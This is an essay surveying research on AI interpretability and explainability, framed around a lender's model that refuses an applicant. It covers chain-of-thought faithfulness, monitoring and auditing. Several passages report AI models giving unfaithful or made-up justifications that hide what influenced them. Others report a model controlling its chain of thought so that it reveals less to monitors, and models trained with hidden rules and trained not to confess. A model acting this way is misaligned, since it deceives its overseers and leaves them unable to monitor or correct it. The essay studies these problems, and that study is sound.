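In his essay, Amodei compares the aim of interpretability to a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on researchers achieving this within five to ten years, but he worries that very powerful AI will come sooner. He says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

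The J-lens results are progress towards that aim, and they came little more than a year after the essay. But "reliably" and "most" are claims about rates, and to support them Anthropic would need to test many models with known faults and report the share of faults its tools find, as well as the share of sound models they wrongly flag. Gurnee and colleagues report signs of the trained-in fault in two deliberately misaligned models. This is encouraging, but two models are far too few to estimate a rate. On the published evidence, Anthropic is not close to showing that it has met the 2027 goal. The longer bet runs to 2030 at the earliest.

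Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) are sceptical of the whole mechanistic programme. If the aim is a complete account of a large model, the error nodes, the missing attention and the effort of reading even a pruned graph all support their view. But the swaps are evidence against the stronger claim that there is nothing intelligible to find. If "spider" were just a convenient label for a pattern in the numbers, replacing it with "ant" would probably not change the answer from eight to six.

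Nanda takes a middle position. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues against his earlier view that interpretability is the one dependable way to catch a deceptive model. He wants a "pragmatic portfolio" that also includes methods such as honeypots, situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. By late 2025 he and his colleagues were advocating a pragmatic approach to interpretability research in general. This view fits the results best. Linear probes worked, partial tools found faults in data, and the blackmail experiment was informative because it combined a honeypot with a change to the model's internals.

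Pragmatism has a drawback for anyone who wants explanations, though. The lender can use a linear probe to detect that a user means harm without learning why the probe flagged that user, and Marks doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability. A developer could make its models considerably safer this way and still be no better able to tell the refused applicant why the memo was unfavorable.

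Marks sees more value in using a model's internals to remove a known bad influence when no available data isolate it. He and his colleagues had tried this on a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, deleting features related to gender without using gender labels. It worked, but so did deleting gendered words from the text, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. The lender's problem is harder because the bank branch can stand in for a deleted postcode.

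## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be relied on?

The lender could read what the model wrote on the way to the recommendation in its memo, instead of tracing the model's internal computations. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. For the refused applicant, it might list her income, add up her monthly repayments, compare the two and conclude that the loan is too risky. This is the easiest explanation to obtain, because the text arrives with the answer and a loan officer can read it without special software.

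*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or dataset also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

Whether the text deserves this depends on the job it does. Sometimes the model needs it. If the applicant has six loans at different interest rates, the model may be unable to work out the total in one go, so it writes down subtotals and uses them. At other times the model has in effect settled on refusal by the time it has read the file, perhaps because of her postcode, and the paragraph about her debts is a justification added afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference as two routes from the prompt *P* to the answer *A*, where *C* is the chain of thought:

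*P* → *C* → *A*  or  *P* → *A*

A model's written reasoning is part of how it reached its answer if the prompt affects the answer only through that reasoning. If the prompt can also affect the answer directly, the reasoning may look just as sensible but have little to do with the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing "performative" reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

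### The hint experiment

Nobody can tell the two routes apart by reading the text, so researchers plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
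4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The design is clever because the researchers know something about why the answer changed, which they almost never know with ordinary questions. They can't be certain, because an unsure model may switch for some other reason and happen to choose the hinted answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their chains of thought did not mention the cause.

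Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young. Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them in under 2% of cases. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they often made up false arguments for the wrong answer instead, which is worse than omitting the hint because it gives the reader something false to believe.

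Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure whether the models acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

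| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by Claude's judgement | By keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the gap, he suggests that his hints were blunter, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters, because Qwen3.5-27B's rate differs by 30 points between two readings of the same transcripts. With the professor hint, the rate over all models was 97.3% by keywords but 53.9% by Claude's judgement. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but about half the time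 gave another reason for agreeing with him. None of these figures can sensibly be quoted as *the* faithfulness of a model, but no model always acknowledged the hint on either measure.

The type of hint also mattered. Claude judged that models acknowledged an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. A note in the applicant's file saying that the lender had refused her before might work much like the second hint.

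She would probably see only the memo anyway, not the chain of thought. A rougher keyword count found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised, but final answers are short and leave out a great deal, so this could be ordinary summarising. Either way, a reader of the memo would miss the reason.

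Models also give unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, with nothing planted in the prompt to bias the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with a different line of reasoning for each. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue that it is shorter when the question is reversed. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

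### What silence about a hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into these results. A chain of thought compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful in what it includes. They reproduced the usual finding on three small models, with at least 80% of chains failing the hint test. Then they replaced the failed chains with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the model had been using text that never mentioned the hint. They also found that part of the hint's influence passed through that text.

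Suppose the applicant's postcode makes the lender's model focus on her debts, and this leads it to refuse her. The paragraph about debts would then be a real step towards the refusal. But she still wouldn't learn that her postcode affected the decision, so for her an incomplete account can be as bad as a false one.

Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that the chains are incomplete. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 90%, while a loan officer who reads one chain would have only a 13% chance of seeing it.

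Training can make models mention hints more often. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a small, single-run experiment in which training on hinted questions improved a monitor's score from 0.47 to 0.82. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will end up training models to mention hints, which is easier than training them to report what influenced their answers.

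METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) raises a different objection, that the hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is little evidence about tasks where it has to write out its reasoning. METR tested how well models could work out each hint with no written reasoning. It called a hint trivial if the model gave the right solution a probability of at least 99%, and said the hint required a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. The three Anthropic hints that METR copied were trivial for every model it tried.

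METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to maths problems that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts, and required whole-number answers to rule out lucky guesses. In 21,272 runs where using the clue required written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

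This is a strong result, but it depends on a relaxed standard. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that the numbers came to it in a dream, then correctly works out 23, its chain of thought counts as faithful because the calculation is visible. Under a stricter standard, which requires models to admit they used the clue, they were unreliable even when the clues were hard. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

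In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much models depend on their written steps. They took reasoning chains that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school maths problems, which a small Google model normally got right 86.5% of the time, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases. The figure was 22.3% on general-knowledge questions (normally 74.8% right) and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems (normally 57.9% right). The kinds of errors inserted into the easy problems also differed from those in the others, but further tests that separated error type from difficulty pointed to difficulty as the main cause.

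A model that recovers from a planted error may have detected it, so recovery doesn't prove that the original step had no effect on the answer. And a model that follows its written steps may still leave out other influences on its answer. Even so, the experiment supports METR's view that written reasoning matters more when the task is hard for the model.

A model may need written reasoning to add up six loans, but not to judge the applicant unfavourably because of her postcode. METR's reassuring figure applies to the arithmetic, while the postcode's influence, which she has most reason to worry about, is closer to the easy hints.

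### A fragile opportunity

Safety researchers can accept an incomplete chain of thought if it still shows when a model is misbehaving, a property they call monitorability. In METR's experiment, a second model read the problem and the first model's output without seeing the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Such a monitor could be very useful, but if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, it would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

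*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, makes the case for monitoring models' written reasoning. It distinguishes between a model's need to think out loud and its mere tendency to do so. The need comes from the design of the transformer. Each token goes through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only from earlier layers to later ones. If an early layer needs a result from a later one, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back in. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 60 layers can't complete 200 successive steps before producing the next token, so it has to write some of the intermediate results as text.

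Korbak and colleagues described monitoring models through their written reasoning as a fragile opportunity. The text may omit relevant reasoning, and people may not always be able to understand it. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which gives the models little incentive to keep their reasoning readable. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. New architectures might also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results.

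As late as March 2026, OpenAI found it reassuring that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's system card describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack. OpenAI adds that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations as well.

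The architecture may be part of the cause. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before producing each token, which can make the written reasoning sparser. Fortune (2026) identifies the design as a looped transformer, which runs through layers more than once. Four passes through 60 layers would allow 240 steps, so the model would no longer have to write out the 200-step calculation. Several experts told Fortune they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, and did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

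OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that the problem goes beyond one architecture. It measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control the one they write. Better initial training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If that is right, the explanation that is easiest to obtain will become less reliable in more capable models, which most need explaining.

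A chain of thought can also mislead whoever checks it, much as persuasive explanations misled people in the reliance experiments. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the difference. The two models are also from the same family, so they may share blind spots. Other studies have found that reading the reasoning helps the checker.

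### Asking the model about itself

The lender could also ask the model whether the postcode affected its recommendation. A fluent answer would prove little, because the model has learned from human writing how people talk about their motives. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state it describes changes. The model must not have inferred the report from its own output, and must in some way register the state before describing it. Lindsey tested the last condition only indirectly.

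He tested such reports by putting a known state into the model himself. To get a direction for "all caps", he recorded the model's activations on a passage in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added this direction to the activations during a new conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

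Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, with the concept injected at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is in a certain state, and the model reports that state 20% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. A denial would lower the auditor's estimate only to 44% (0.40/0.90). Reports that get the concept right may also contain invented details. The same model described the injected thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey could not verify.

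Another experiment gives better evidence that models can draw on earlier internal states. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. When he also added a vector representing "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model replied that the word was intentional. The model was apparently using those earlier activations to judge what it had been about to write, but the experiment also shows that altering them can make its report false.

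A model's reports also depend on how people prompt it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default denied noticing anything. Using the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens, they found clear signs of detection inside the model that faded in its last layers. When they added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial may therefore partly reflect how it has learned to talk about itself, even when its activations contain information about the state it denies.

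## Why has a decade of research not settled which methods work?

Researchers disagree about feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning, with some defending each method and others thinking it misleads. From 2017 to 2021, the American defence agency DARPA funded a large programme on explainable AI to find out which methods work.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA wanted military users, such as an analyst deciding which flagged videos to report or an operator sending a drone on a mission, to understand an AI system, trust it when they should, and manage it well. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes a plan in which eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features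 people could recognise. Others built more structured models, or probed a black box from outside, as LIME does.

Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation was effective. The plan had participants do a task under four conditions:

- with the new system and its full explanations
- with the new system and no explanations
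- with the new system and partial explanations
- with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself

Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations add. The last condition shows whether users lose anything by switching to an explainable system. The teams were also to measure whether users could predict the system's behaviour, knew when not to rely on it, and did their task better.

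This was a good design, but its choice of tasks was weak. In the first phase, each team picked its own test problem. One used an Atari game and pedestrian detection, another used robots doing daily chores in virtual reality, and a third used news sites and social media. If explanations helped with pedestrian detection but not with news, the difference could have come from the method, the task or the users.

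By July 2021 the programme's studies had involved 12,700 participants, about 85% of whom worked through an experiment unsupervised. Turek listed the main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from that month. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations also helped more when the AI was wrong. That finding is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which explanations made people accept bad advice, and Turek gave no effect sizes that would help. The only evaluation report he cited dates from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

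The successes he singled out mostly concern engineers and testers. A technique called guided zoom checks whether an image classifier is using the same kind of evidence it relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, and by 1.4 points on both dogs and aircraft. Another tool helped people find classifiers that an attacker had sabotaged through their training. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

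A third success is harder to interpret. Radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnoses a collapsed lung. Afterwards they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned how the algorithm behaves, which was one of DARPA's aims, but a patient would want to know whether the radiologists had become better at diagnosis.

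Turek presented the disappointments as conditions for success rather than as failures. Afroogh and colleagues are blunter, citing research showing that the methods have mostly helped developers debug, although DARPA had meant them for end users.

### Different goals, different winners

Researchers were arguing about their goals before the programme produced any results. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in understandable terms to a human, a definition that *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) still quotes. A year later the subtitle of Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* called the concept important but "slippery". The 2017 definition shows why, since it doesn't specify which human, or what the human wants the explanation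 for.

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman compared three answers, using one document to represent each group. The last column shows how each answer applies to the lender.

| Group | What it wants from explanations | What would count as success at the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Control, better performance, new knowledge | An engineer discovers that the model uses the postcode |
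| Deployment | The system's reasons, strengths, weaknesses and likely behaviour | A loan officer can tell which files the model will misjudge |
| Governance | Protection against bias, compliance, a say for the people affected | The applicant can contest her refusal |

One explanation can succeed in the first row and fail in the other two. Newman cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods, mostly to help their own engineers check models. They struggled mainly because they were unclear about what the explanations were for.

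Even researchers who agree on the audience may disagree about whether an explanation should describe the model or the outcome it predicts. Suppose a loan applicant's bank balance depends on her savings and on how recently she was paid. Her savings predict repayment and the date of her payday doesn't, but a good model will still use the date to subtract recent wages from her balance. An explanation that attributes much of the prediction to payday is then faithful to the model but wrong about who repays loans.

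Afroogh and colleagues object to attributions of this kind because they want explanations to be about the real world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the correct explanation as the inputs that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Benchmarks built on these two definitions would give the payday attribution opposite scores.

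Afroogh and colleagues also think the goals are incompatible, because no explanation of a complex model can be both faithful and simple enough for most users. They would therefore prefer that experts verify a system's outputs and that researchers study its internals as a separate scientific question.

However, their verdict on the field depends on the goal they chose. They judge it by whether explanations give end users well-founded trust, and they treat debugging as a secondary benefit. Someone who wanted only debugging tools could read much of the same evidence and conclude that the field had done rather well. Keeping the goals separate seems right, but it doesn't require giving up any of them.

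### How often researchers ask people

If explainability means that a person can understand the explanation, somebody has to check that a person does. Suh and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried to find out how often researchers do this. They spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers:

1. They looked for titles and abstracts with a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning", or with the abbreviation "XAI". Leaving out reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, they found 18,254.
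2. Among these, they searched for "human", "user" or "end-user" followed by a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers.
3. Three people scored each of the 253 on whether it had tested its method on people. They judged 16 to be off topic. Of the rest, 109 had not done a test and 128 had.

The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news page gives 126, which also rounds to 0.7%.) Suh had expected 30% or 40%.

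The figure is almost certainly too low. The second search omits "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, and misses papers that mention their participants only in the main text. Nobody scored the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, one in five papers had evaluated explanations with users, nearly thirty times the share Suh and colleagues found.

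The denominator is also questionable, because it includes any paper with the right words in its abstract, whether or not the paper claims to help lay people understand anything. A proof that an attribution method can't answer a certain question needs no human participants. A biologist who uses an explanation method to find a gene can check the gene in the laboratory. Suh and colleagues concede this point about scientific discovery and suppose that such papers are a small minority, but they didn't count them. A paper that offers engineers a debugging tool should still show that it helps them debug, because they are human users too.

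Using only the 237 relevant papers as the denominator gives 54%, which is too high because the search selected papers that discuss human evaluation. The fair denominator would be papers claiming that a particular group of people will understand the explanation, but nobody has counted those. For new methods at leading conferences, the most believable figure available is one in five, which is still low for a field that usually claims people will understand its output.

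Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many recruited students instead of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that contained obvious errors. Some of the papers without tests claimed that their method didn't need testing because it was explainable by design.

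Even the results of better studies are hard to combine. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that interactive explanations raised trust in some studies but not in others. The studies differed in their users, tasks, algorithms, procedures and measures, so the survey could not generalise from them. An earlier survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), analysed 97 papers with human evaluations and found that they hardly drew on the cognitive or social sciences.

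Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability. It is the right test of whether people understand an explanation, but it can't show whether the explanation is true. The refused applicant would have found her letter about debts clear, and so might a thousand applicants in a well-run experiment, whether or not her debts were the reason for the refusal.

### No answer key

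Researchers test a program that recognises cats by comparing its answers with labels that people have given the same photographs. But people can't label the program's reason for calling something a cat. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) identifies this lack of reference answers as an obstacle to comparing explanation methods and assessing their faithfulness.

Researchers often fall back on judging whether an explanation looks sensible. In Nauta and colleagues' survey, one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence. This practice favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. For example, a saliency map that merely traces the outline of a bird can pass for an explanation of a bird classifier.

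Having a machine judge the explanations doesn't necessarily help. Researchers who label sparse-autoencoder features often score the labels with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a label and a snippet of text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of this test, covering 500 features of a small model. In the genuine examples, the snippet was 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest response in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked therefore scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The language models apparently didn't use this rule, since they rarely agreed with it in the few cases where it was wrong. But the rule's score shows that a scorer can do very well on the test without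 any information about the label's quality.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes counting an explanation as good if it picks out the features that best predict the model's outputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. But this test can credit a feature the model never uses. If everyone in a postcode earns the same, postcode predicts the score of a model that reads only income just as well as income does. The test may suit someone who wants to forecast the model's decisions, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which features the model uses.

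### Planting the answer

Researchers can test explanation methods on a model whose workings they know in advance. The simplest way to make one is to generate artificial data from a known formula. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods for tabular data under controlled conditions like these and found that none was best across all of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two stricter approaches. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or force a network during training to compute its answer in a prescribed way.

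A common approach for language models is to train a hidden rule or behaviour into an existing model and see whether an investigator can recover it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 copies of a small Google model. Each copy learned to answer yes or no to cases described by ten facts, using a rule that depended on one to four of those facts. In one scenario the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

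There were three groups of models. The first learned to give the true reason after its answer, and the second learned no reasons. The third learned to give a confident but false reason based on entirely different facts, such as that the user was unauthorised and the request was complex.

The test for each model went as follows:

1. An investigator, itself a language model, saw the target model's answers to 10 of 100 cases.
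2. It also received either nothing more, or the reason the target gave when prompted, or the output of one interpretability tool on the same 10 cases.
3. It wrote down its best guess at the rule.
4. A second language model applied the guess to the other 90 cases, and the score was the share of the target's answers it predicted correctly.

The three groups are necessary because a tool can seem to uncover a rule that the investigator could have learned by asking. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add:

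gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*)

Here *I* is the information about the model's decision on a new case that the tool's output adds to the case itself, the observed answers and the model's stated reason. If the tool only repeats that reason, *I* is zero and so is the gain. A useful tool needn't add much information, since the formula allows a gain of 5 percentage points when *I* is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms).

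When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false reasons or none, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gains from a variant called relevance patching. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues' analysis, the outputs of these three tools mostly reflected which facts the model was reading and their values. Such a tool would show the lender that its model had read the applicant's debts, which the lender already knew, but not whether the debts affected the decision.

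The test put sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing at a slight disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made versions that other researchers had trained before anyone planted the rules, so the tools may have had no feature for what the model had just learned. But an auditor in a hurry would probably use ready-made tools too.

*AuditBench* (2026) planted a wider range of behaviours in 56 language models and trained them all not to confess. An automated investigator tried to find the behaviours with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and read its replies. The best of these used other language models to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that did well when tested on their own didn't make the investigator more successful, so a tool's good score may not carry over even to an audit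 of the same models.

### Comparison with simple methods

A method can also be accurate but not worth using. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones at two practical tasks. The first was detecting whether a text that a model is processing contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second was steering a model to write about the concept. For the detection task, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept, so the correct answers were known.

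For steering, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three (3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), or zero if any of them was zero. A model that repeatedly wrote "Golden Gate Bridge" would get 2 for the concept but 0 overall if it ignored the instruction.

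Simply asking the model in the prompt to include the concept steered it best, followed by further training. For detection, one of the best methods was a plain difference of averages:

*w* = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

Wu and colleagues scored each new text by how strongly its activations pointed in the direction *w*. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The researchers also introduced a method that did fairly well at both, but like the difference of averages, it learns each concept from labelled examples.

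Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, steering with those features worked nearly as well as one of AxBench's fine-tuning baselines. This suggests that some of the earlier failure came from badly chosen or badly labelled features. But relying on labelled data gives up an advantage of sparse autoencoders, which is that they don't need it.

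Neither result settles whether the features are the ones the model itself uses, because AxBench's answer key covers only what is in a text.

### From planted rules to learned ones

Planted behaviours are a reliable answer key only if the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The other six might have shown the behaviour on different prompts, but an investigator who reported finding nothing in them could have been right, and the benchmark would still have marked the report wrong.

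Audit results also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. In AuditBench, models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Since the two methods give different results, researchers can't safely assume that results from either will hold for behaviour that nobody planted.

Zhong and colleagues admit that they gave up some realism, and they don't claim that their models store the rules as explicit decision trees. They argue that failures are still informative, because a method that does poorly on a short rule about ten named facts is unlikely to work in a real audit. This is reasonable, although a tool might work better on habits that a model acquired over its whole training than on a rule added at the end.

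Success on planted rules is weaker evidence. Each of the 720 models was trained on 100,000 examples of a single tidy rule, and the researchers kept only those that followed it more than 95% of the time. The lender's model learned to use postcodes from old loan records, where they were mixed in with everything else that predicts repayment, and it may use them for some applicants and not others. A method that recovers the tidy rule could easily miss this one, and the lender would have no known rule to check the result against.

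## Why have companies and laws not closed the gap?

Unreliable methods only partly explain why the refused applicant gets a poor letter. The lender could have chosen a scoring model that its staff can read. It could also rerun its neural network with a different postcode in her file to see whether the result changes, which takes seconds. Whether it takes these steps depends on what it gains from them and what the law requires.

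### Who pays for an explanation and who benefits

Suppose two firms offer scoring models to the lender, which tries both on the records of 10,000 past loans. The first model would have cut the default rate from 4% to 3.5%, preventing 50 defaults. At a loss of $5,000 each, that would have saved $250,000. The second model predicts slightly less well but gives more faithful explanations. The lender can't test those in the same way, because nobody has a set of correct explanations to check them against. It can only compare sample letters, and an unfaithful letter may read just as well as a faithful one. The second firm will probably lose the sale, because it spent money on a quality the lender can't see.

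Even a lender that could recognise faithful explanations might not want to pay for them. Suppose the explanations cost the lender $300,000 a year and save each of 6,000 refused applicants $100 on average, because fewer people waste a year fixing the wrong problem. The explanations are worth twice what they cost, but the lender pays the whole bill and the applicants get nearly all of the benefit. Applicants also can't reward a lender for good refusal letters, because they choose a lender before they know it will refuse them.

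An honest explanation can also hurt the company that gives it. A company that admits to the postcode effect in a letter gives the applicant evidence for a discrimination claim. Detailed reasons might also show competitors which facts predict default, and show future applicants what to put on the form to get approved.

This argument is plausible, but its first step needs a qualification. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and a model that has already seen the questions will score well without being any better. Buyers can therefore compare published scores easily without learning which model is best. (A lender that tests models on its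 own loan records mostly avoids this problem.)

### What the transparency index can show

The index is the best long-running evidence on what AI companies choose to disclose. It scores each company out of 100 on 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as the main sources of licensed data or the water used in the final training run. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including its tests, risks and safeguards, and the remaining 36 cover its use and effects.

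None of the 100 indicators covers whether the developer can give a correct reason for an output. Two come fairly close, one about a detailed description of the model's architecture and the other about "intermediate tokens", the model's chain of thought. But the lender could have both for its language model and still not know why the memo recommended refusal.

The index therefore can't measure explainability, but its scores can be used to test part of the incentive argument. If companies had good reasons to become more transparent voluntarily, the scores should have risen over time. The average rose and then fell back, but each edition used a different method, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

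| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Source of the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Companies' own reports |
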